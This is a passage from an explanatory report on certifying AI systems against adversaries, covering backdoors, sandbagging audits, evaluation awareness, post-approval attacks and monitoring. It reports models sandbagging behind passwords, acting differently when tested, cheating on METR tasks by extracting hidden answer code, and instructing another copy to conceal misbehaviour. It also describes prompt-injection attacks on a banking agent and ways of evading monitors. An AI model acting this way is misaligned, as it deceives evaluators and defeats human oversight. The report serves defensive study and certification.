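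Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box result to some deep networks, with a different kind of backdoor. The trainer keeps a secret list of numbers, z, and adding z to any input leaves the model's output almost unchanged:

‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

where M(x) is the output for input x and δ is very small. If a system decides whether two pictures match by comparing such outputs, the trainer can make two very different pictures match. Anyone else would need an impractical amount of computation to find such a pair. The trainer's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m), where the first layer compresses n numbers into m.

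Even an examiner with unlimited computing power can tell the two networks apart only slightly better than by guessing. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the advantage is √(m/n) for a layer that compresses n numbers into m, or 0.1 when it compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. The result holds only if the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, the other layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. Ordinary language models have no such first layer. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 construction covers some language models, but it is far from practical, and even its honest models must contain deliberately scrambled programs.

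An attacker who can only tamper with training data is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who supplies m training examples with labels that depend on a secret trigger rule. If the trained model responds to the trigger as intended, the training program has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with m labelled examples and the same program can learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both performed at chance when it was designed to be unlearnable.

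The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, though, and white-box access doesn't supply them. They usually come from successful red-teaming or from an incident, so Kaneko's result will probably help someone investigating an attack more than someone deciding whether to approve a model beforehand.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes backdoors without detecting them, which it compares to washing off germs that nobody can see. The method queries the model on random inputs and uses the responses to work out the answer for a suspicious input, without ever relying on the model's own answer to that input.

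The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a number such as 1,000. It gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 300 + 450, the user picks a random number, such as 720, and has the program compute 300 + 720, which gives 20, and 450 − 720, which gives 730. The program then adds 20 and 730 to get 750. A wrong answer planted at 300 + 450 rarely matters, because the user hardly ever enters that sum. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats the process 101 times with different random numbers, the most common answer is right about 99% of the time.

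This works because the correct answer to one sum follows from the correct answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that related methods work when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple rules such as shallow decision trees. These conditions concern the true labels, not the model, so a dishonest provider can't break them. The methods also need only black-box access. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models, but no known rule derives the correct label of one road-sign photograph from the labels of random others.

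Randomized smoothing is much weaker here, although it looks similar, because it queries the model only near the input in question, and a dishonest trainer can plant wrong answers throughout that region. The 2022 paper found that adding noise helps only if the defender knows how much the backdoor changes the input. A buyer also can't count on some extra training to remove a backdoor, since the signature-based kind can survive it.

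A certifier may do better by controlling the training. In the white-box constructions, the provider tampers only with the random numbers, so the customer could supply those numbers and require a proof that training used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that such proofs take considerably more work than the training. The approach also suits only a provider who contributes only computing power to a fixed procedure, and most buyers want the provider's expertise too.

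### An auditing game with hidden sandbaggers

Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a misleadingly low score can lead them to release it with too few. A dishonest developer might train a model to score low. A model could also score low by accident, for example if developers try to remove a dangerous skill but only suppress it. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform to further some other goal.

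In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a blinded game with two partner organisations to see whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five language models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. Each team had three or four people. The tasks included science questions, programming, tic-tac-toe and computer-security exercises. For comparison, the blue team had one weak model that it knew to be harmless.

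The red team had trained two of the five models to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a hidden password. The password worked like a backdoor in reverse, because it triggered good performance. It also proved that each model was holding back, since the rules required it to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. On a question that involved counting eleven musical instruments, one of these models, Cedar, counted eleven with the password and eight without it. The weaker model it imitated counted six. The other three models were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits and made the third look larger than it was.

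In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. A probe is a simple formula for detecting a chosen feature, here deception, in a model's internal computations. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

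| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign, switched between languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on security exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five benign would have got three right. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Reading the models' answers had misled the team, because Cedar made believable mistakes and the benign models behaved oddly. The probes would have given somewhat better predictions, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

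Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean bringing out a model's full capability, for example with better prompts or brief extra training. Training was by far the most useful method. Training each sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored its full performance. A password-locked model already has the skill, so the training presumably only has to change when the model uses it. Training on other kinds of task, or training the model not to refuse requests, did not work.

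The blue team nevertheless failed to catch Oak in the second phase, because it ran out of time before it could train Oak on a security exercise. It didn't train Yew at all. More time would probably have corrected both mistakes, but not every false alarm, since the same training sometimes raised the scores of benign models too.

That ambiguity matters less to a certifier than to someone trying to prove deception. If a model's score on a dangerous task rises above the permitted level after training on a single example, the model can do the task with very little help, whether or not it was hiding the skill before. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging until they have a reliable way to detect it.

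The results may overstate how well training restores hidden capabilities, because a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms without having been trained to. The red team trained the concealment in directly, as a malicious developer might. This may have made it harder to detect than accidental sandbagging, partly because the models could underperform without writing out a plan that someone could read. The rules also barred the red team from training a model to defeat the probes, which a real developer could do. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and all the tasks had clear right answers. The game included too few models, and only one blue team, to give a detection rate.

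Developers have begun to look for sandbagging in their own models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of one such check. An automated grader searched a random sample of transcripts for signs of sandbagging, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. Staff also looked into tests on which later versions of the model scored much lower than earlier ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic conceded that subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions "could easily go undetected".

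The blog suggests that the best protection may be the link between related skills, since a model that is good at chemistry and poor only at dangerous chemistry would stand out. This is sensible, but the auditing game suggests a way round it. The red team had Cedar underperform on many tasks so that its scores would look consistent.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure, and different methods give different results. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 models with publicly available parameters to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819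 for people.

Much of this ability came from recognizing a format. The best score fell to 0.622 on a set of prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. One model's score dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, slightly worse than guessing. However, probes could still distinguish tests from real use almost perfectly after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. A model may therefore contain information about being tested that it doesn't use when asked about it.

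The measured effect of model size also depends on the method. In the study of 37 models, a tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 to the score, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes on 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that awareness followed a power law in model size. Both findings may be right, because the first study measured models' answers and the second measured their internal representations.

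A certifier needs to know whether any of this changes behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with and without each of four added framings, such as a statement that the situation was real or that someone would grade the answer. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, though some changes were large. In one model, a hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 percentage points. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that someone would grade the answer and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

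In a separate experiment with one model and 2,587 pairs of prompts, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was described as hypothetical. Compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Adding a sentence about a test differs from a model noticing one on its own, so these experiments may overstate or understate the effect in a real evaluation.

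**What models write about being tested.** Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and evaluators can search that text for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared such remarks with probe readings in six open models. The probes distinguished test prompts from real conversations reasonably well in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. Prompts that the probes rated as test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark. The test prompts and real conversations came from different collections, so the probes may partly have picked up differences in style.

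A model's silence about testing is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised a test. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* reports a small experiment on a model known to add type hints (notes in program code about the kind of data involved) when it recognised a test. The experimenters discarded every response that mentioned a test and sampled again until none did. The type hints still appeared about half the time.

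A model's remarks about being tested can still be informative when they appear. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied how one open model responded to the 55 harmful requests that most often led it to mention a test. The model complied 57% of the time when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities, but only 25% of the time when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. A single figure for "evaluation awareness" hides this difference. They also inserted such remarks into the model's reasoning to find out whether the remarks cause the change in compliance, but the paper contradicts itself about which kind raised compliance, so the experiment provides little evidence.

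Remarks of this kind seem to be getting more common. A researcher who had worked with OpenAI reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that their frequency rose from 2% early in one training run to 20.6% late in it. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Bharadwaj summarises a finding by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that these remarks make newer open models look safer in tests than they are.

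Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model. The model had remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, names the evaluator as Apollo Research and criticises Anthropic for treating the matter as a footnote. Declining was the right decision, because a favourable report would have described only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. But it also left anyone relying on the assessment with one less piece of evidence.

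**Making tests harder to recognise.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool that imitates the environments where people actually use models. Realistic surroundings may not be enough, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was.

Researchers can also make a model treat a test more like ordinary use by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal computations. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered their model away from evaluation awareness, 38% of its remaining remarks about testing concerned its limits, the kind of remark associated with refusal, compared with 44% before. An evaluator who reports only that awareness fell by half may therefore have left much of the problem in place. Steering may also change behaviour for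 reasons unrelated to testing, so the evaluator should try a random pattern of the same strength as a control.

### Cheating for a higher score

A model can cheat without any sign that it has recognised a test. Training rewards it for high scores, and sometimes the easiest way to get them is to exploit a flaw in the scoring. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied this behaviour in models that reason before answering. The models rarely mentioned being tested, but the researchers could read only part of the reasoning, so they treated their count of such mentions as a lower limit. Models that reasoned for longer exploited flaws slightly more often, though the effect differed a lot between models.

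In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, could not get a usable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated (METR, 2026). METR was using a set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

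The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR leaves them out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the examiner leaves those four tasks out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Leaving out cheating attempts also discards evidence. When METR did so, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

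METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. An institution that has to rule out a dangerous capability needs an upper estimate, and METR's usual method doesn't provide one, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it properly without the shortcut. Where possible, the examiner should close the shortcut and run the task again. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a rerun with clearer rules would show how much of the cheating is due to the wording.

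A weak automated judge can distort a result even if the system under test does nothing to exploit it. In the study of 37 models, Nayan and colleagues first scored responses to harmful requests by looking for keywords. This method found a significant effect of framing in 1 of the 140 comparisons, while a language model that judged the same kind of responses found 21. An examiner who used only keywords would have concluded that framing made almost no difference.

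Language models also make mistakes as judges. Zhuang and Aranguri checked a sample of their judge's decisions by hand, without knowing what it had decided or whether they had steered the model. They agreed with the judge's classification of remarks about testing in 91.7% of cases for the unsteered model, but in only 72.7% for the model steered towards evaluation awareness. An evaluator who had checked only unsteered responses would have overestimated the judge's accuracy on steered ones. Nayan and colleagues ran harmless requests through their system twice with identical wording. The results differed by only 0.14 percentage points on average, so random variation in the software can't explain the effects they found.

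A score doesn't show how a model got it, so an evaluator looking for cheating needs a record of each attempt. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and told it about incidents from the model's use inside the company. These included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. It also valued OpenAI's practice of not training the model on its written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions there.

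METR says it could become more worried if the next model misbehaves much less, because the model may have learned to avoid detection. If METR is right, a certifier would need more than a clean record to tell whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour better. One way to get further evidence is to plant known misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitors catch.

METR also did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It adds that a traditional test before release can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's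 internal systems.

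## Does a certificate still hold after the inspection ends?

METR doubted that a traditional test before release can show whether a model has only become better at evading its monitors. Singh (2026) proves a broader limit for any kind of system in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, a single-author preprint from Fujitsu Research of Europe. If nobody inspects a system once it is in use, no test before deployment can rule out harm from an adversary who can behave exactly like a harmless system until approval, can see that the approval is final, and keeps its access afterwards.

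If a banking assistant reads messages from outside the bank, an attacker who can write some of them could send nothing unusual during the test, then start hiding instructions in the messages after approval. A provider could also change the product after approval. A model that recognises tests could behave well during testing and differently afterwards, if it could also tell that testing had ended for good.

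### How much harm a certificate can allow

Singh shows that the adversary can expect to cause at least this many extra harmful events:

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

The certificate permits H uninspected uses. A harmful event occurs in each use with probability v if the system is under attack and p if it is not. The institution approves a clean system (one that nobody is attacking) with probability at least 1 − γ.

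Suppose a certificate permits 40 uninspected uses, v is 0.9, p is 0.225 and the institution approves 95% of clean systems. After approval, the attacked system causes an average of 40 × 0.9 = 36 harmful events and the clean one 40 × 0.225 = 9. Multiplying the difference of 27 by the 95% chance of approval gives about 25.7 extra harmful events. An institution could reduce that number to zero by refusing every system, which is why the formula includes the share of clean systems it approves.

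The proof compares two copies of a system, one clean and one with a dormant adversary. Until approval, both produce the same evidence with the same probabilities. So any evaluator, even one who chooses tests at random and keeps the choices secret, will approve the second copy as often as the first. After approval, the adversary becomes active, and each use adds v − p to the expected harm.

If an evaluator can inspect a model's parameters, an adversary hidden inside the model must make those parameters look normal, as well as the model's behavior. Undetectable backdoors show that this is possible for some models. An outside attacker who waits until the inspection ends leaves nothing in the model for the evaluator to find.

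### Why the test's own guarantee still holds

Singh's experiments use a sequential test, in which the evaluator approves the system as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In effect, the evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each trial that harmful events occur at a low rate, p₀, rather than a high one, q. Each trial multiplies the stake by (1 − p₀)/(1 − q) if no harmful event occurs and by p₀/q if one does.

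With p₀ = 0.225 and q = 0.88, these factors are about 6.46 and 0.26. If the true rate is 0.88, the bet is fair, because 0.12 × 6.46 + 0.88 × 0.26 is about 1. A gambler at fair odds has at most a 1 in 160 chance of ever turning 1 into 160, so if the evaluator approves a system only when the stake reaches 160, a system whose event rate stays at 0.88 or higher throughout the test has at most a 0.625% chance of approval.

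A system with a dormant adversary doesn't have a high event rate during the test, so approving it doesn't break this guarantee. The error comes from applying the guarantee to later use, when the rate has changed.

These settings are lenient. Three trials without an event are enough for approval, since 6.46³ is about 270. A system with any constant event rate up to about 0.58 will eventually pass. Singh describes 0.88 as a setting for studying the problem and doesn't propose it as a safety threshold.

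Early approval also gives the adversary more time to cause harm if the evaluator then stops looking. Suppose two evaluators each have 40 trials and approve every clean system, one after 10 trials and the other after 30. With v = 0.9, the adversary can expect to cause 27 harmful events in the first evaluator's remaining trials and 9 in the second's. Waiting until the last trial removes this opportunity, but the adversary can still cause harm during the H uses that follow.

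### What a stricter test would cost

An institution might respond by requiring much stronger evidence. The table shows the smallest expected number of trials needed to rule out a given rise in the event rate above 0.45. The figures are for a test that approves 95% of systems with a rate of 0.45 and at most 0.625% of systems with the higher rate.

| Rise to exclude | Expected trials, at least |
|---|---|
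| 0.20 | 56 |
| 0.10 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 923 |
| 0.02 | 5,747 |
| 0.01 | 22,942 |

Ruling out a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. The robot experiments allowed 40 trials per system in this setting, far too few to rule out a rise of 0.10. A stricter test is useful against ordinary faults and against attackers who are active from the start. But if an adversary stays dormant for all 22,942 trials, the bound on later harm does not change, because it depends on how often the institution approves clean systems, not on the test's length.

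### Attacks that start after approval

Singh tested in simulation whether an adversary could meet these conditions. In one set of experiments, language models planned the movements of two robots on a packing task, and the attack suppressed warnings that a plan would bring the robots too close together. Singh defined a harmful event as a planned distance between the robots at or below a set threshold. The attacking program could switch the attack on or off every four episodes. The evaluator approved the system after three episodes, and the attack began with the fifth. Of the 36 usable episodes after approval, 34 contained a harmful event.

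This was the most successful run. With a different attack and simulated workspace, the same strategy produced events in 14 of 31 episodes after approval, although that program could switch only every eight episodes. Some events occur even without an attack, so neither figure measures how much harm the attack added.

A second experiment does measure this, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. A language model acted as a banking assistant, and the attack was a prompt injection in text that the model read through its tools. The assistant committed a violation if it sent money to the attacker or changed the account password. All 48 tests ended in approval. After each test, two copies of the system received the same four tasks, with only one of them under attack.

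The attacked copies committed violations in 96 of 192 tasks. The unattacked copies committed none in 191 tasks and timed out on one more. Even if that timeout counts as a violation, the attack added an average of 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

An institution could try to hide the end of the test from the adversary. Singh gave the adversary's role to another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and didn't tell it when approval came. Before each task, the model received a signal that read "review" 80% of the time during the test and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it put the probability that the test was over at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards.

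With these signals, the attacker caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks after approval, compared with 1.41 when the signals were random. A fully informed attacker would have caused about four, so hiding the approval roughly halved the harm. A program that began attacking at the eighteenth task caused 1.77, which suggests that making the end of the test unpredictable matters as much as keeping it secret. The advantage from the signals is uncertain because some outcomes are missing, and the least favourable assumptions about them remove most of the advantage. Approval of a public product can hardly be hidden, since anyone can see when it goes on sale.

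These experiments show that the strategy can work, but give little evidence of how often it would. Singh installed the attacks, and the attackers were separate programs or models with instructions to cause harm, so no system became dormant on its own. The experiments used no physical robot, and a short planned distance doesn't necessarily mean a collision. The code and episode records are unpublished, so others can't check the results in detail, though the proof doesn't depend on them.

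### Monitoring that can revoke approval

The bound assumes that approval is final and that nobody watches the system afterwards. An institution can change both by monitoring the system in use and withdrawing approval when harmful events become too frequent.

Repeating an ordinary test every day would cause too many false alarms. If each daily test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a clean system, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Singh uses the betting method in reverse, betting that the event rate is above a reference rate, p₀. The monitor divides its stake evenly among many possible attack rates, because nobody knows in advance which one the attacker will choose. It stops the system permanently when the stake reaches 1/α times its original size. The chance of stopping a clean system whose rate never exceeds p₀ is then at most α over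 the whole period.

For a period of at least eight uses, the number of harmful events in excess of the reference rate can't be larger than

√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)

This limit applies even if the adversary knows the rule and can see the current stake. The table compares the limit, for p₀ = α = 0.05, with an unmonitored attack that succeeds in half of all uses.

| Uses | Largest excess with monitoring | Expected excess without monitoring |
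|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 292 | 4,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,284 | 450,000 |

With a hundred times as many uses, the limit grows only about elevenfold, which is close to the square root of 100.

The limit depends heavily on the reference rate, p₀. If the clean rate is 0.01 and p₀ is 0.05, an adversary can add up to 400 events in 10,000 uses without exceeding p₀, on top of the 292 in the table. This additional harm grows in proportion to use. A dormant period helps the adversary here too, because a long run without events leaves room for a burst later. Setting p₀ close to the clean rate reduces the problem but requires a precise estimate of that rate, so extensive testing before approval is still useful.

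A simpler monitor bets on only one attack rate. An adversary can choose a lower rate that is still harmful but unlikely to raise an alarm, and the excess grows in proportion to the number of uses. Singh calculated the best possible attack over 100 uses, with a reference rate of 0.225 and an event rate of up to 0.88 under attack. It caused 35.2 excess events against the simpler monitor and 13.7 against the one that spreads its bets. Over 200 uses, the excess against the monitor that spreads its bets rises to about 20.

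**The monitor in practice.** Singh then let GPT-5.6 Luna attack the banking assistant for up to 24 tasks, in 48 matched runs for each condition. Luna had access to the monitor's exact rule and the current value of the stake. In the table, "single rate" refers to the simpler monitor.

| Monitor | Violations per run | Tasks completed or attempted per run | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 | 24.00 | 0 of 48 |
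| Single rate | 4.71 | 16.69 | 38 of 48 |
| Many rates | 3.81 | 12.21 | 45 of 48 |

Much of the reduction comes from stopping the assistant, which also ends its useful work. Without a monitor, half of all tasks led to a violation. At that rate, 12.21 tasks would have produced 6.1 violations, so running fewer tasks accounts for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The other 2.3 were avoided because the attacker held back under monitoring. Neither monitor stopped any of the 48 runs without an attack.

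The attacker didn't use the best strategy, which Singh calculated would have caused 5.62 violations against the better monitor. The mathematical limit is too loose to be useful in so short a run, because for 24 tasks it allows an excess of 12.4 events, more than the 10.8 the attacker achieved without any monitor. In a replay of earlier recordings with only four tasks each, the monitor reduced violations from 2.00 to 1.56.

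### What monitoring requires

The monitor needs trustworthy records of what happened in each use, because an attacker who can edit the records can hide the attack. Some harms also take a long time to appear. If a bank takes a month to discover fraudulent transfers, the monitor has no evidence of them until then, and the attacker may have made thousands more in the meantime.

Someone must also be able to stop the system. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't withdraw one whose parameters other people have downloaded. The stop has to cover every copy that the adversary can reach. If the company restarts the system under a new name, with a new stake, the adversary gets a new allowance of events before the next stop. If stops are permanent, an attacker can shut down a useful service by causing enough events to trigger one.

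Finally, people must be able to repair or tolerate the harm that occurs before the alarm. A bank can often reverse a few fraudulent transfers, for example. But a monitor that reacts to events can't prevent the first fatal collision, which nobody can reverse. For irreversible harms, Singh says the system needs a trusted restriction on the action itself. A separate controller might block any movement that would bring two robots too close, whatever the planning model outputs.

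### Inspection games

Long before machine learning, people knew that someone could break the rules after the last inspection. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation that they may have an interest in violating. The subject began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing and environmental surveillance, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). That paper treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which inspectors must use limited resources strategically.

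Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in two periods. The other player gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 for obeying the rules. If the inspector always inspects in the first period, the other player waits and gains 1 in the second. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. A violation in the first period then goes undetected with probability 2/3, for an average gain of 1/3. The other player also gains 1/3 on average by waiting and violating in the second period only if the inspection has already happened.

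von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the general case. For one planned violation in n periods with m inspections, and with the same payoffs, the average gain is

C(n − 1, m) / (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m))

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. Over ten periods, the gain is 0.82 with one inspection, 0.48 with three and 0.20 with five. If the inspector uses all five at the start, the gain is 1, the same as with no inspections at all. Certification before deployment, with no inspection afterwards, follows this last schedule.

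The inspector can announce the inspection probabilities as long as the actual dates stay secret. Von Stengel shows that committing to them publicly can help. In a version of the game where a detected violation harms both sides, the other player obeys the rules while any inspections remain. After the last inspection, nothing in the game prevents violations.

These results assume that an inspection always catches a violation in progress and that detection ends the game. Both assumptions are optimistic for AI systems because an examiner may not recognise an attack and an attacker may return through another account. The model still explains why fixed renewal dates do little against a dormant adversary. Suppose an institution splits the 40 uses in the earlier example into four periods of ten, with a new test before each. If a clean system has a 95% chance of passing each test and the institution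 withdraws any system that fails, the expected extra harm falls only from 25.7 events to 23.8.

Random checks during use work better. If an examiner secretly checks each use with probability 5% and always recognises an attack when checking, someone who attacks in each of 40 uses has a 13% chance of escaping detection. Attacking less often lowers the risk of being caught, but also does less harm.

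### When a certificate should expire

Even without an adversary, the evidence behind a certificate can go out of date. Singh found harmful events in 9 of 40 unattacked robot episodes during calibration, but in only 1 of 32 inactive episodes in a later experiment with the same recorded model and settings. If the true rate had still been 9 in 40, the chance of seeing so few events would have been 0.3%. Another set of unattacked episodes had harmful events in 6 of 39, so the true rate is unclear, and Singh couldn't identify the cause of the drop. The observed rate fell in this case, but a rise could invalidate an approval even if nobody had changed a setting.

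An institution can decide in advance which changes require which tests. The table gives a reasonable starting point, based on what each kind of evidence covers.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model parameters | Proofs and attack results for the old parameters | Proofs, adaptive attacks and ordinary tests |
| New tool or source of data | The threat model and tests of the whole system | Attacks through the new tool or data |
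| New hardware or arithmetic | Proofs that assume a particular way of rounding | Proofs and a comparison of outputs |
| New kind of attack | Failed attacks and estimates of what a break costs | The new attack, adapted to the system |
| New conditions of use | Failure rates measured under the old conditions | Tests on inputs from the new conditions |

Giving a system a new tool can matter more than replacing its model. If a language model could only write text when the institution tested it, an injected instruction could do little more than make it produce bad text. If the model is later able to send email or make payments, the same instruction can cause a loss, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

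For a small model update, a tester can reuse some of the earlier evidence. Every new failure is either a failure of the old model too or an input on which the two models disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + disagreement rate

Suppose earlier tests showed with 95% confidence that the old model fails on less than 0.1% of inputs, and the old and new models then give the same answers to 3,000 random inputs. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the models disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs. The new model's failure rate is therefore below 0.2%, with at least 90% confidence. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers to compare the models.

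This shortcut covers only ordinary inputs, because an attacker can search for the few inputs on which the models differ. The tester should also compare each update with the last fully tested version. Ten updates that each change 0.1% of answers may together change 1%, and a provider could split a large change into small ones to avoid a full test.

New attacks need a different rule because they make test results obsolete without any change to the system. The modified ring attack did this to the tests of the repaired KataGo, and a provider's update log would not have shown it. The institution therefore needs to follow attack research and require a retest when someone breaks a similar system. It also needs to set an expiry date in case it misses an attack. With yearly retests alone, a weakness that becomes public at a random time stays untested for six months on average.

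Frequent retests also produce more wrong refusals, as daily tests would. The institution can divide its permitted error among the tests, for instance by allowing each of ten tests a 0.5% chance of a wrong refusal, but every test then needs more trials to detect the same fault. It can instead use a sequential method that controls the error over the whole period, as the monitor does.

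## What do existing certification schemes and AI laws require?

Institutions were certifying products against attackers long before they had to consider language models. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body decides whether to issue a certificate. The certificate covers attackers up to a stated strength, which buyers can compare with the strength of the attackers they expect.

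### How Common Criteria rates an attack

Evaluators measure an attacker's strength as attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack takes. Common Criteria's handbook for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), bases the score on five factors. The table shows selected values.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, six months 17, longer 19 |
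| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient person 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, known to only a few people 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built types 9 |

The evaluator totals the points for each successful attack. Developers claim one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, VAN.1 to VAN.5, and the lowest total determines whether the claim holds.

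| Lowest score of any successful attack | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 |

If a developer claims VAN.5 and an evaluator breaks the product with an attack rated at 21 points, the evaluation fails, although the same product could have met VAN.4. Evaluators also have to search harder at the higher levels. At VAN.2 they rely on general experience of similar products, while at VAN.4 and VAN.5 they must plan how to go through all the design evidence.

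The handbook works through an attack on a login with a four- to six-digit PIN. The digits must all be different and can't form a run such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit PINs. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. Finding the PIN takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman with ordinary equipment can do this, so the handbook gives the attack one point and the login fails at every level.

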